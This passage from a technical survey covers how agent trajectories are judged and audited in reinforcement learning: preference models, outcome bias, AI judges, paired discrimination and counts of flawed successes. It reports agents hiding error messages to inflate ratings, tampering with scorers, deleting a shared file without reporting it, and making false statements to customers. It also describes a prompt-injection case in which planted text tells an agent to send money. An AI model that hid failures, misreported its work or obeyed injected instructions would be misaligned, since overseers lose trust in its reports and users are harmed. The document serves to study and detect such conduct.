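However, learned values contain errors. If the best action in some state scores slightly above 0, an agent could keep returning to that state to collect the score again instead of finishing. Knox and colleagues found that the damage depends on the largest total score available from such a loop. They recommend taking the highest-scoring action in each state, which needs no further reinforcement learning and doesn't reward loops.

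The opposite mistake is worse for decisions that involve luck. Suppose people always prefer a winning bet to the safe option and the safe option to a losing bet, and an algorithm treats these choices as judgments of the decision. Half the comparisons then favour betting and half favour playing safe, so the algorithm scores the two decisions as equally good, whatever the prize.

### Asking raters to judge one or the other

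A developer can try to remove the ambiguity by telling raters what to judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game. They showed people each segment's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate it, or only changed the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

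| Intervention | Target | People (treated / control) | Significant shift to target | Better learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | partial return | 39 / 42 | yes | yes |
| Show the number | regret | 43 / 42 | yes | yes |
| Train people | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | no |
| Train people | regret | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
| Train people, then switch games | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
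| Train people, then switch games | regret | 10 / 10 | no | yes |
| Change the question | partial return | 9 / 9 | yes | yes |
| Change the question | regret | 9 / 9 | no | yes |

Showing the number is impractical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the true reward. Training worked within one game, but training in regret didn't carry over to a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people already fitted the regret model better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

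They also tested the question about decision-making in a version of the game with chance, where tunnels moved the van to a random exit. The wording did not significantly shift people towards regret, and the learned rewards were better only with larger sets of preferences. Another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", did shift people towards regret, although the researchers had designed it to make people consider where the van ended up. With ten people in each group, these results are weak evidence about any particular wording, but they suggest that developers should test a question on raters before relying on it.

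The two kinds of judgment can also complement each other. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' lottery example, one kind shows that winning is better than losing, and the other shows that buying a ticket is a bad idea. For the refund task, a rater could judge separately whether the customer got the right amount and whether the agent had good grounds for paying.

### Outcome bias

Raters who try to judge only the decision may still let the result influence them, a tendency called outcome bias. In five studies, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, including everything the decision-maker had known and how the decision turned out. The students rated the thinking as better when the result was good, although those the researchers asked said results shouldn't count.

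Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, looked for something similar in language models that write lessons from their own work. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools. In a log of at least 180 earlier runs, the better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. A model read about one further run, whose result the researcher had assigned, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, that run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

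Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when the lesson came from an unlucky failure of the better tool. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, the rate was 0.4%. Lessons from lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect (0.4% with the lesson and 0.3% without).

The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after an unlucky failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect came from tasks whose log didn't include a note that failures were independent. In those tasks, switching tools might be reasonable, because a tool that has just failed could be broken. When the log included the note, the effect was about 4 percentage points instead of 18, but switching was then clearly a mistake.

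When Nakayashiki told the models writing the lessons to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the rate after an unlucky failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%.

These models were writing advice, not training labels, so the rates don't transfer to AI judges. The weak effect of lucky successes is only partly reassuring, because the fresh session could see from the log which tool was better. A training algorithm that receives a good label for a lucky path doesn't have a log it can use to correct the mistake.

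A rater who doesn't know the result can't be influenced by it. Developers can therefore have the rater judge the decisions first and show the result afterwards, although the later steps of a long trajectory often reveal it.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF teaches when raters have to guess at some of what happened. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true value of trajectory $\tau$ and $o(\tau)$ the part of it that the rater sees. From this, the rater forms a belief $B$ about which trajectories could have produced it, and judges by their average value:

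$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau)) \, G(\tau')$$

If the same trajectory always looks the same to the rater, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the model with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, not the highest average $G$. This is a general form of the problem of leaving relevant information out of what the rater sees, and collecting more comparisons doesn't fix it.

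One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 if the user sees the error, and −5 if the agent hides it, because the problem is then harder to fix. Leaving the computer untouched is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message can't tell whether the agent did nothing or hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that it did nothing, a hidden failure is rated 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding the error gets the higher rating whenever the rater puts that chance above 20%.

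Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the model makes its work look better than it is, whether or not it intends to deceive. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the model sacrifices some actual performance to make a good impression, such as by filling the output with long logs so that the rater doesn't underrate its work. They proved that when RLHF under these conditions produces a model that falls short of the best one, the model shows at least one of these behaviours.

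The result would not hold if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model tends to behave. Their estimates would then be right on average, even if they saw nothing of a particular attempt. Real raters don't have this knowledge, particularly while training is changing the model.

Lang and colleagues also considered an algorithm that accounts for the rater's beliefs. In some cases, it recovers the true values up to a constant, which is enough to find the best behaviour. In others, very different values would produce exactly the same preferences, so the algorithm can't choose between them. It also requires knowing what raters believe about the parts they can't see, which developers rarely know. Showing raters the missing steps is usually simpler.

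### An AI judge that sees only the reply

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what an AI judge misses when it sees only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The experiment used a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure for refunds. The software would issue a refund even if the agent hadn't checked eligibility, as many real payment systems would.

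A scripted agent produced correct trajectories. To make each faulty trajectory, Mohammadi changed one thing in a correct one and reran it, so that the tools' answers remained consistent with the agent's actions. This gave 300 faulty trajectories, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. With 100 correct ones, there were 400 trajectories, all with labels that were right by construction.

The main judge was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One version received the request and the reply, and the other received every step, with instructions to check each one against the procedure. The table gives each version's recall, which is the share of faulty trajectories it flagged, with its paired discrimination (explained below) in brackets.

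| Fault | Changes the reply? | Judge sees only request and reply | Judge checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | no | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | no | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds the wrong amount | no | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before finishing | yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
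| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The first judge's recall is misleading for refunds made without an eligibility check. It flagged three quarters of them, but it can't have detected the missing check, because the reply was identical to the one in the correct trajectory. The judge was flagging ordinary replies. It flagged 33 of the 100 correct trajectories, including 13 of 17 full-price refunds, but none of the 50 in which the agent rightly passed a request to a human because the purchase was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Two kinds of fault had high recall just because they could occur only where a refund was due.

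Mohammadi had told this judge that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of failure, so an obvious gap in the instructions doesn't explain the false alarms. The judge that checked each step flagged none of the 100 correct trajectories.

### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty trajectory with the correct one it came from. If $\hat{y}$ is 1 when the judge flags a trajectory and 0 when it doesn't, then over $n$ pairs

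$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\hat{y}(\text{faulty}_i) - \hat{y}(\text{correct}_i)\big]$$

$\Delta$ is +1 for a judge that flags every faulty trajectory and no correct ones, and 0 for a judge that flags both equally often, including one that flags everything. For the invented promises, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of 50 faulty trajectories and 17 of the 50 matching correct ones, so $\Delta$ = (25 − 17)/50 = 0.16.

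The comparison is necessary because a judge can achieve high recall by flagging nearly every trajectory. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model instructed to check each step had 99% recall, but it flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, including all 100 correct ones. Its paired discrimination was −0.01.

Separating the faults by whether they led to a wrong result doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong result and 45% of those that didn't. After pairing, these figures fall to +0.39 and +0.05, and all of the remainder comes from the two kinds of fault that changed the reply.

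Paired discrimination is also close to what matters for training. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a judge's tendency to reject a certain kind of request affects the whole group and largely cancels out. If attempts that the judge accepts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, correct attempts earn $\Delta$ more on average than matching faulty ones. When $\Delta$ is 0, the attempt that made the eligibility check gets no higher reward on average, so the reward gives training no signal to favor it.

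### Seeing the steps and checking them

The two versions of the judge differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw. Mohammadi later ran all four combinations in one session on newer software. When the judge couldn't see the steps, neither instruction helped with faults that left the reply unchanged. When it could see them, paired discrimination on these faults was +1.00 if it was told to check each step and +0.69 if it was told to judge only the reply. The judge told to assess only the reply still caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of 50 requests about invented products and 6 of 50 repeated lookups.

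The new software also lowered the reply-only judge's recall on the same four faults from 34–76% to 20–26%, with the same model and prompt. Paired discrimination stayed at zero, so recall can change even when a judge gets no better or worse at finding faults.

The judge that checked each step rarely enforced the procedure's rule that the agent tell customers only what the records supported. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to the replies. The judge flagged a false promise of a voucher all 8 times, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 times. In one case, the agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and accepted the trajectory with 92% confidence.

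Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost and didn't help, because the verdicts usually missed the same promises. A separate check that compares each statement in the reply with the records might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test one. If this judge supplied the reward, training would discourage the voucher promise but have little effect on the other three promises.

These rates come from one small model and one simulated shop, so stronger judges may do much better. But any judge, however strong, that sees only the request and the reply, with no access to tools or records, will still score zero on average on faults that don't change the reply.

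Real mistakes may also be harder to catch than inserted ones. Mohammadi let the same 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests itself. A rule-based checker found faults in 13, all because the agent stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops in the same session. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a solution.

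### Running a paired test

A developer can apply the same method to another judge:

1. Collect trajectories in which every step is correct, either from a scripted agent or by careful review.
2. Make one change at a known step and rerun the edited trajectory, so that the tool results still fit. Include faults that resemble mistakes the agent has made.
3. Record whether each fault changes anything the judge will see, and whether the final result is still right.
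4. Give the judge each faulty trajectory and its correct original with identical instructions.
5. Calculate paired discrimination for each kind of fault, and report the false alarm rate on correct trajectories beside it.
6. Repeat the test after changing the judge's model, prompt or software.

The developer should vary the wording of text that the agent invents. Each of Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used one of four sentences, so they provide less information than 50 different promises would.

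The test also needs enough correct trajectories. A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 of them could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If the rate were that high and 5% of the agent's trajectories were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be right. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 370 correct trajectories without a false alarm.

### Length and suggestion

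AI judges sometimes prefer longer answers. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between a good reply and the same reply with repeated sentences added. It chose the padded version in 7.5% of cases in English and 25% in Hindi. These are rough estimates, based on only 40 judgments per language. KC also proposes adding redundant steps to an agent's trajectory to test for the same bias in step-by-step judging, but reports no results.

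Information from earlier reviews can be a bigger problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an agent had succeeded. They added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the trajectory and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note led judges to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten right without it. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led them to reverse about 10%.

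In 67–75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then abandoned it in favour of the note. Giving such a judge access to more evidence wouldn't fix this. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one added line not to rely on earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. A developer who has an earlier reviewer's verdict can avoid this trade-off by keeping that verdict out of the judge's prompt and comparing the two verdicts afterwards.

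## Auditing the trajectories that passed

A developer who has tested a checker can use it to estimate how many passing trajectories are flawed successes. Four research groups published such figures in 2026, ranging from under 1% to 83%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a flaw, so the developer should define a flaw before anyone reads a trajectory.

### Running an audit

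1. Write down what counts as a violation. Keep different kinds apart, such as forbidden actions, skipped checks, false statements, formatting breaches and disorderly work.
2. Draw passing trajectories at random from attempts that the training run's own grader accepted, with only a few from each task.
3. Check every step. Use a program where the rule allows it (did the agent look up the date before paying?) and a person or an AI judge elsewhere (did the reply misstate the policy?).
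4. Validate the checker in both directions. People should read the trajectories it flagged and also a random sample of those it accepted.
5. Report each kind of violation separately, with the number of trajectories and an interval.

Step 3 is easier for some tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into terminal tasks, so a program can count the agents that take them. The count doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it covers only the planted kinds of cheating.

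An audit of the trajectories that passed shows how many flawed attempts training is rewarding. Predicting whether flawed attempts will become more common also requires auditing a sample of failures in the same way.

### How many trajectories to read

If a share $p$ of all passing trajectories is flawed, a random sample of $n$ contains no flawed ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a search that found nothing:

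$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no violations in 100 successes therefore still allows a rate of about 3%. A bound of 1% needs about 300 successes, and a bound of 0.1% about 3,000. (The figures given earlier for a judge's false alarms, 3.6% and 370, are slightly larger because they come from two-sided intervals, which leave only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

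If the sample contains one violation, the developer needs 473 trajectories instead of 300 to support the 1% bound. The developer should choose the sample size beforehand, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the bound too low.

When the sample does contain violations, the Wilson interval works well even for small numbers. For $k$ violations in $n$ trajectories, its 95% limits are

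$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

with $z = 1.96$. Five violations in 100 give an interval of 2.2% to 11.2%, and 50 in 1,000 give 3.8% to 6.5%.

Both formulas assume that trajectories are independent. Attempts at the same task tend to share faults, so 300 attempts at ten tasks are less informative than one attempt at each of 300 tasks. A common correction divides the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With 30 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts count as only 77. Even if none of them contains a violation, the true rate could be almost 4%.

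### Allowing for the checker's mistakes

Suppose a checker catches a share $s$ of the flawed trajectories and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the sound ones. Then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a judge flags 12% of passing trajectories and catches 80% of the flawed ones. The true share of flawed passes is then 9.3% if the judge's false alarm rate is 5%, but only 2.9% if that rate is 10%. Planted faults can be used to estimate the catch rate $s$ and the false alarm rate $f$, but real faults may be harder to catch.

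Reading some of the judge's actual verdicts avoids that problem. Suppose the judge flags 120 of 1,000 passes, and people confirm 100 of them. They also read 150 of the 880 that the judge accepted and find three violations, which suggests about 18 among the 880. The estimate is then 118 flawed successes, or 11.8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from those three violations. The Wilson interval is roughly 6 to 50 missed cases, so the total could be from 10.6% to 15%.

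Reviewing only the flagged cases can't show how many the checker missed. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating in one review of agent transcripts, but warned that its tool could have missed others. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested its monitor on cheating examples that people had identified by hand, but still treats the rates of cheating it finds as lower bounds.

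### Coding runs that looked disorderly

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) audited coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked benchmark of real software bugs. It started with 2,614 attempts by eight models at 60 tasks and kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing attempts. Of the 1,815 attempts at those tasks, 1,136 had passed the tests.

A program labelled each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. For each attempt, it merged other passing attempts at the same task into a branching map of known solutions. It then scored the attempt on how much of the map it covered and how steadily it moved from exploring to implementing to verifying, and penalized backtracking and blind retries. Sahoo and colleagues called a pass "lucky" if it scored below 47 out of 100.

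By this measure, 122 of the 1,136 passes (10.7%) were lucky. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The program sorted the 122 into five groups:

| Group | Passes | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | repeated, poorly planned attempts until one works |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | a partial fix that the tests accept |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | a short run with no verification |
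| Divergent but valid | 15 | a different approach that also works |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | a very long, unfocused run |

A "lucky" pass here is roughly a pass that looks like a failure, because the cutoff was the score that best separated passes from failures in a pilot study. Unlike the lucky paths described earlier, these attempts didn't have to break a rule or reach the right result by chance. Sahoo and colleagues set the cutoff using one scoring formula but applied it to scores from a second formula that gives every passing attempt ten extra points. A different cutoff would change the headline rate even if the agents behaved the same.

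The 41 incomplete fixes, 3.6% of all passes, would matter most for training, because the tests would reward unfinished work. But the program identified them by signs such as low coverage of the map, so some may be complete fixes that took a shorter route. Brute force is mainly inefficient when tests take few resources to run and the agent can undo its edits. Sahoo and colleagues point out that it becomes more serious when actions are irreversible. The 15 divergent but valid passes have no obvious flaw, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 9.4%.

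Using passing attempts as the standard is a deeper problem. If most successful attempts at a task share a bad habit, that habit becomes part of the map, and the program doesn't count it as waste. An attempt that avoids the habit may then score worse for being unusual. Models that pass often can also contribute more attempts to the maps, so the standard may resemble their style. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rates and the lowest lucky rates, which could reflect better work, this effect or both. In a test on one task, the choice of attempts to merge accounted for 64% of the variation in scores.

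Sahoo and colleagues validated their program's labels for individual actions against labels from five software engineers and two language models. These labellers agreed closely on 200 actions, and the program matched their consensus 93.8% of the time. This agreement supports the labels used to calculate the score, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would reject attempts that score below 47.

### False statements to customers

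Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, compared agents' behaviour with a written policy on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then acted as judge, with access to the policy, the correct result and the full transcript.

Cao and colleagues' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, counts a success only if it also passes six yes-or-no checks. They call a success that fails any of them "corrupt". In each setting, 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt. The figures for the shop and the airline were 56% and 38% for Kimi, and 76% and 78% for Mistral. The checks also changed the ranking in the shop. Mistral had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi there (68% versus 61%), but a lower one after the checks (16% versus 27%).

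The researchers then read all 131 corrupt airline successes and sorted the violations. The table combines the last two checks:

| What the judge checked | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions followed the policy | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| Statements about the policy were correct | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% |
| Statements about data were correct | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% |
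| Claimed actions matched real ones | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Agent respected the user's wishes and answered questions | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

Each column breaks down one model's violations, and the first row contains a minority of them for every model. Many of the others were false statements, such as an invented policy or a wrong refund figure. Comparing databases can't detect these, but the customer may act on them.

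The manual review confirmed 94–95% of the corrupt cases, so false alarms explain little of the result. That is reassuring because the method uses six checks, and small error rates add up. If each check independently failed 3% of sound trajectories by mistake, about 17% of them would fail at least one check.

The review of those 131 cases doesn't show how many corrupt successes the judge missed. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own transcripts and had the lowest corruption rate. The rate also counts a small misstatement the same as an unauthorised refund, a limitation Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

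Cao and colleagues also report flaws in the benchmark. Some task definitions leave out legitimate ways to help the customer. Sometimes one part of the grader accepts such an alternative but the database comparison penalises it. The simulated customer sometimes confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message, before the agent can act. The attempt then passes by accident if the correct result is an unchanged database. GPT-5 often promised to act after the customer confirmed but then didn't, and the simulator may have caused some of these failures. Cao and colleagues say that few cases are affected.

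### Breaches of format

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports the highest rate of violations among trajectories that passed. Its tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether a trajectory followed them. For the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of actions. It found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet trajectories with a perfect benchmark score.

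Most of the violations were minor. Of the 723 that AgentPex counted in Claude's trajectories, 449 were messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool. The instructions forbade this, but it usually had no effect on the result. In one example, a customer asked the agent to find and cancel duplicate flight bookings, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex still flagged four messages that combined text with a tool call, four remarks that were too subjective or polite, and a failure to look up the bookings again afterwards.

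The missing lookup was a step in a plan that GPT-5 mini had predicted for the task. A developer who uses such a tool should distinguish between departing from a predicted plan and breaking the operator's rules, since an agent can reasonably choose a different plan.

Claude's rate can't be used to estimate other models' rates. GPT-4.1 combined text with a tool call 29 times, and o4-mini never did. But o4-mini was the only model that changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity, which it did seven times. A single count of all violations would make Claude look far worse than o4-mini and hide the violation that a shop would care about most.

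In Sharma and colleagues' validation, people reviewed only 13 flagged violations of the rules about replies. They found no false alarms, but with so few cases the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The review didn't cover the rules about the order of actions, where the ban on combining text with tool calls mainly belonged. The 58 successes also aren't a random sample of the model's work, because the researchers selected trajectories to balance successes, failures and complexity.

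Running the judge cost about two cents per trajectory, so checking 300 would cost less than $6. The main expense in an audit of that size is the time people spend validating the judge.

### Forbidden actions

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) counted violations with a program instead of an AI judge. The program replays a trajectory and tests each tool call against rules based on a written policy. Yu's main purpose was to train agents on the program's verdicts, but the training data also show how often successful trajectories broke the rules.

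On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the program found a violation in 1 of 152 successful attempts in one set and in 10 of 189 (5.3%) in another. In the first set, a similar program was already blocking forbidden calls while the agent worked. The second set had no such protection, so its rate better indicates how often the success check passes attempts that contain violations.

Yu also counted violations on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents in which an attacker can hide instructions in the data that the agent reads. For example, an agent might open a file to do its task and find a message telling it to send money to a stranger. In Yu's count, 71 of 570 successful trajectories (12.5%) contained a violation.

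The program's verdicts were repeatable, but 26 of those 71 were probably false alarms, in which it flagged the very action the user had requested. One banking rule, for example, forbade payments to recipients who appeared in neither the user's messages nor the account's records, and it blocked a payment that the task required. Without the 26, the rate is 7.9%. But the rules also allowed payments to anyone already in the account history, so the count leaves out any of those payments that an attacker requested.

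Yu recommends a test that takes little effort and would catch the false alarms. Before training, the developer replays the starting model's trajectories through the program and looks for successful runs in which the program would refuse an action that the task requires. The program identifies the rule behind each refusal, so the developer knows which rule to fix.

### Comparing the counts

The intervals in this table account for luck in sampling, as if every attempt were independent. They don't account for errors by the checker.

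| Audit | What counted as a flaw | Flawed / successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues, coding | low process score | 122 / 1,136 | 10.7% | 9.1–12.7% |
| Cao and colleagues, GPT-5, airline | any of six failed checks | 32 / about 120 | 27% | 20–35% |
| Cao and colleagues, Mistral, airline | any of six failed checks | 63 / about 80 | 78% | 68–86% |
| Sharma and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | any breach, including format | 48 / 58 | 83% | 71–90% |
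| Yu, airline, calls blocked | forbidden tool call | 1 / 152 | 0.7% | 0.1–3.6% |
| Yu, airline, calls not blocked | forbidden tool call | 10 / 189 | 5.3% | 2.9–9.5% |
| Yu, AgentDojo | forbidden tool call | 71 / 570 | 12.5% | 10.0–15.4% |

Counting only actions against the policy brings the airline results much closer together. Cao and colleagues' percentages fit totals of 37 violations for GPT-5, 46 for Kimi and 95 for Mistral, of which about 13, 14 and 23 were such actions. Even if each came from a different trajectory, they would affect only about 11%, 15% and 29% of the models' airline successes. For comparison, Yu cites earlier results in which 17 of 98 passing airline runs (17%) by another model, Gemma 4 26B, broke a rule.

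The choice of model accounts for much of the remaining difference. On the same airline tasks and with the same judge, Mistral's corruption rate was almost three times GPT-5's. The checkers also differed in what they could detect. Yu's program tested airline tool calls against 16 rules, while Cao and colleagues' judge could apply the whole policy but might misread it.

A developer therefore can't use a rate from one of these audits to judge another training run, but the results do show that they can't assume a low rate just because the grader is a program.

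### Cheating by newer models

Newer models have appeared since these audits. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

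According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each agent attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

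Gray Swan divides by all runs, whether or not they passed, and counts cheating rather than every breach of policy, so these rates don't measure the share of successes that were flawed. If cheating helps an agent pass, cheating will be more common among successful runs than among all runs.

The published figure is also an average over scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer whose tasks resemble that scenario would need the rate for that scenario alone. The tests cover finished models, which may behave differently from the checkpoints that produced their training data.

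### When a pass already implies good conduct

Yu attributes the low airline rates to the benchmark's test for success, which compares the final database with the expected one. A forbidden change to a booking therefore often makes the attempt fail. On AgentDojo, an agent that completes the user's task can pass even if it also obeys the attacker.

Suppose half of all attempts break a rule, and attempts that follow the rules pass 60% of the time. If breaking a rule doesn't affect the result, half of the passing attempts will have broken one. If attempts that break a rule pass only 3% of the time, that share falls to about 5%, even though the agent breaks rules just as often.

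A low violation rate in an audit can therefore have two causes. The outcome check may already reject attempts that break the rules, or the current model may rarely break them. The second cause gives no protection if the model's behaviour changes during training. Gemma had 17 violations in 98 passes, so the airline check doesn't catch everything. For example, the policy requires an agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a change, but the final database is the same whether or not the agent asked.

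A developer can find out which cause applies by inserting one forbidden action into a correct trajectory, rerunning it and seeing whether it still passes the outcome check. In the refund task, a second payment would make the attempt fail, so a passing trajectory can't include one. Skipping the eligibility check would make the attempt fail only if the customer was ineligible. Reading another customer's messages would never change the result, so the developer would have to look for it in the trajectories.

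## Dividing one outcome among the steps

If an outcome label covers everything that matters, a developer can keep it and estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome. A step deserves credit for how much it raised the chance of a good outcome. Several kinds of methods try to measure or approximate that change, and they differ in the resources they need and when they fail.

### Restarting from intermediate points

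The most direct method is to stop an attempt partway, let the model finish the task several times from there, and count the successes. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this for mathematics problems. From the state $s_t$ just before step $t$, the model writes $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \ldots, \eta_K$, and their average reward estimates the chance of success:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

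The step's advantage is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it:

$$\hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Every token in the step gets this value. The model doesn't train on the continuations, which serve only to estimate the chance of success.

Suppose 8 of 10 continuations succeed from the point just before a step and 3 of 10 succeed from the point just after it. The step's estimated advantage is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. A success rate $p$ measured on ten continuations has variance $p(1-p)/10$, so the standard error of the difference is

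$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10}} \approx 0.19$$

The 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to −0.12, so the step almost certainly did harm, but it could have been a minor mistake or a fatal one. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 142 continuations from each point.

This one estimate requires 20 partial trajectories. The point after one step is also the point before the next, so a six-step attempt needs continuations from six points, or 60 partial trajectories. Those from earlier points have more steps left to run. If they all finish at step six, they contain 210 steps in total, 35 times as many as the original attempt. For a 50-step attempt, the ratio is 255.

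Training can tolerate noisier estimates than that. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that even a few continuations per point worked, although accuracy improved as they raised the number from 1 to 3 to 9. With nine continuations, each training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The method still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and a third of the time for the smaller one.

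Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether PPO's second network, which predicts success, could pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

VinePPO was also more accurate than GRPO on two mathematics benchmarks, with a larger gap on the harder one. Both methods trained on 64 attempts per question, but VinePPO also generated continuations in addition to those attempts, so the two didn't use equal amounts of computation.

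Restarting a mathematics solution from an intermediate step only requires feeding the text back into the model. Restarting an agent also requires restoring its environment. If a shop's database still contains a refund from the first continuation, the second continuation starts from a different situation. Zhang therefore separates three operations that papers often treat as the same: feeding the text back in, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the external environment. Zhang also recommends running nominally identical branches several times to measure how much their results vary when the step stays the same.

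### Branching where the model is unsure

Most steps may not need this treatment. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 294 states that a search agent reached while answering 70 questions. At each state, they resampled the agent's next action and then let the agent finish without further randomness. In more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the result. In about 10%, it had a large effect, with a standard deviation in reward above 0.4.

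CARL starts new branches where the model is most uncertain about its next action. It estimates each state's chance of success by averaging over the branches below it, and trains only on actions at states where it branched. It was more accurate than GRPO while updating on 72% fewer actions.

Uncertainty is an imperfect guide to importance. States where the choice mattered tended to have higher uncertainty, but a model that always skips the eligibility check isn't uncertain about skipping it, so this method would rarely try running the check.

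### Comparing steps taken in the same situation

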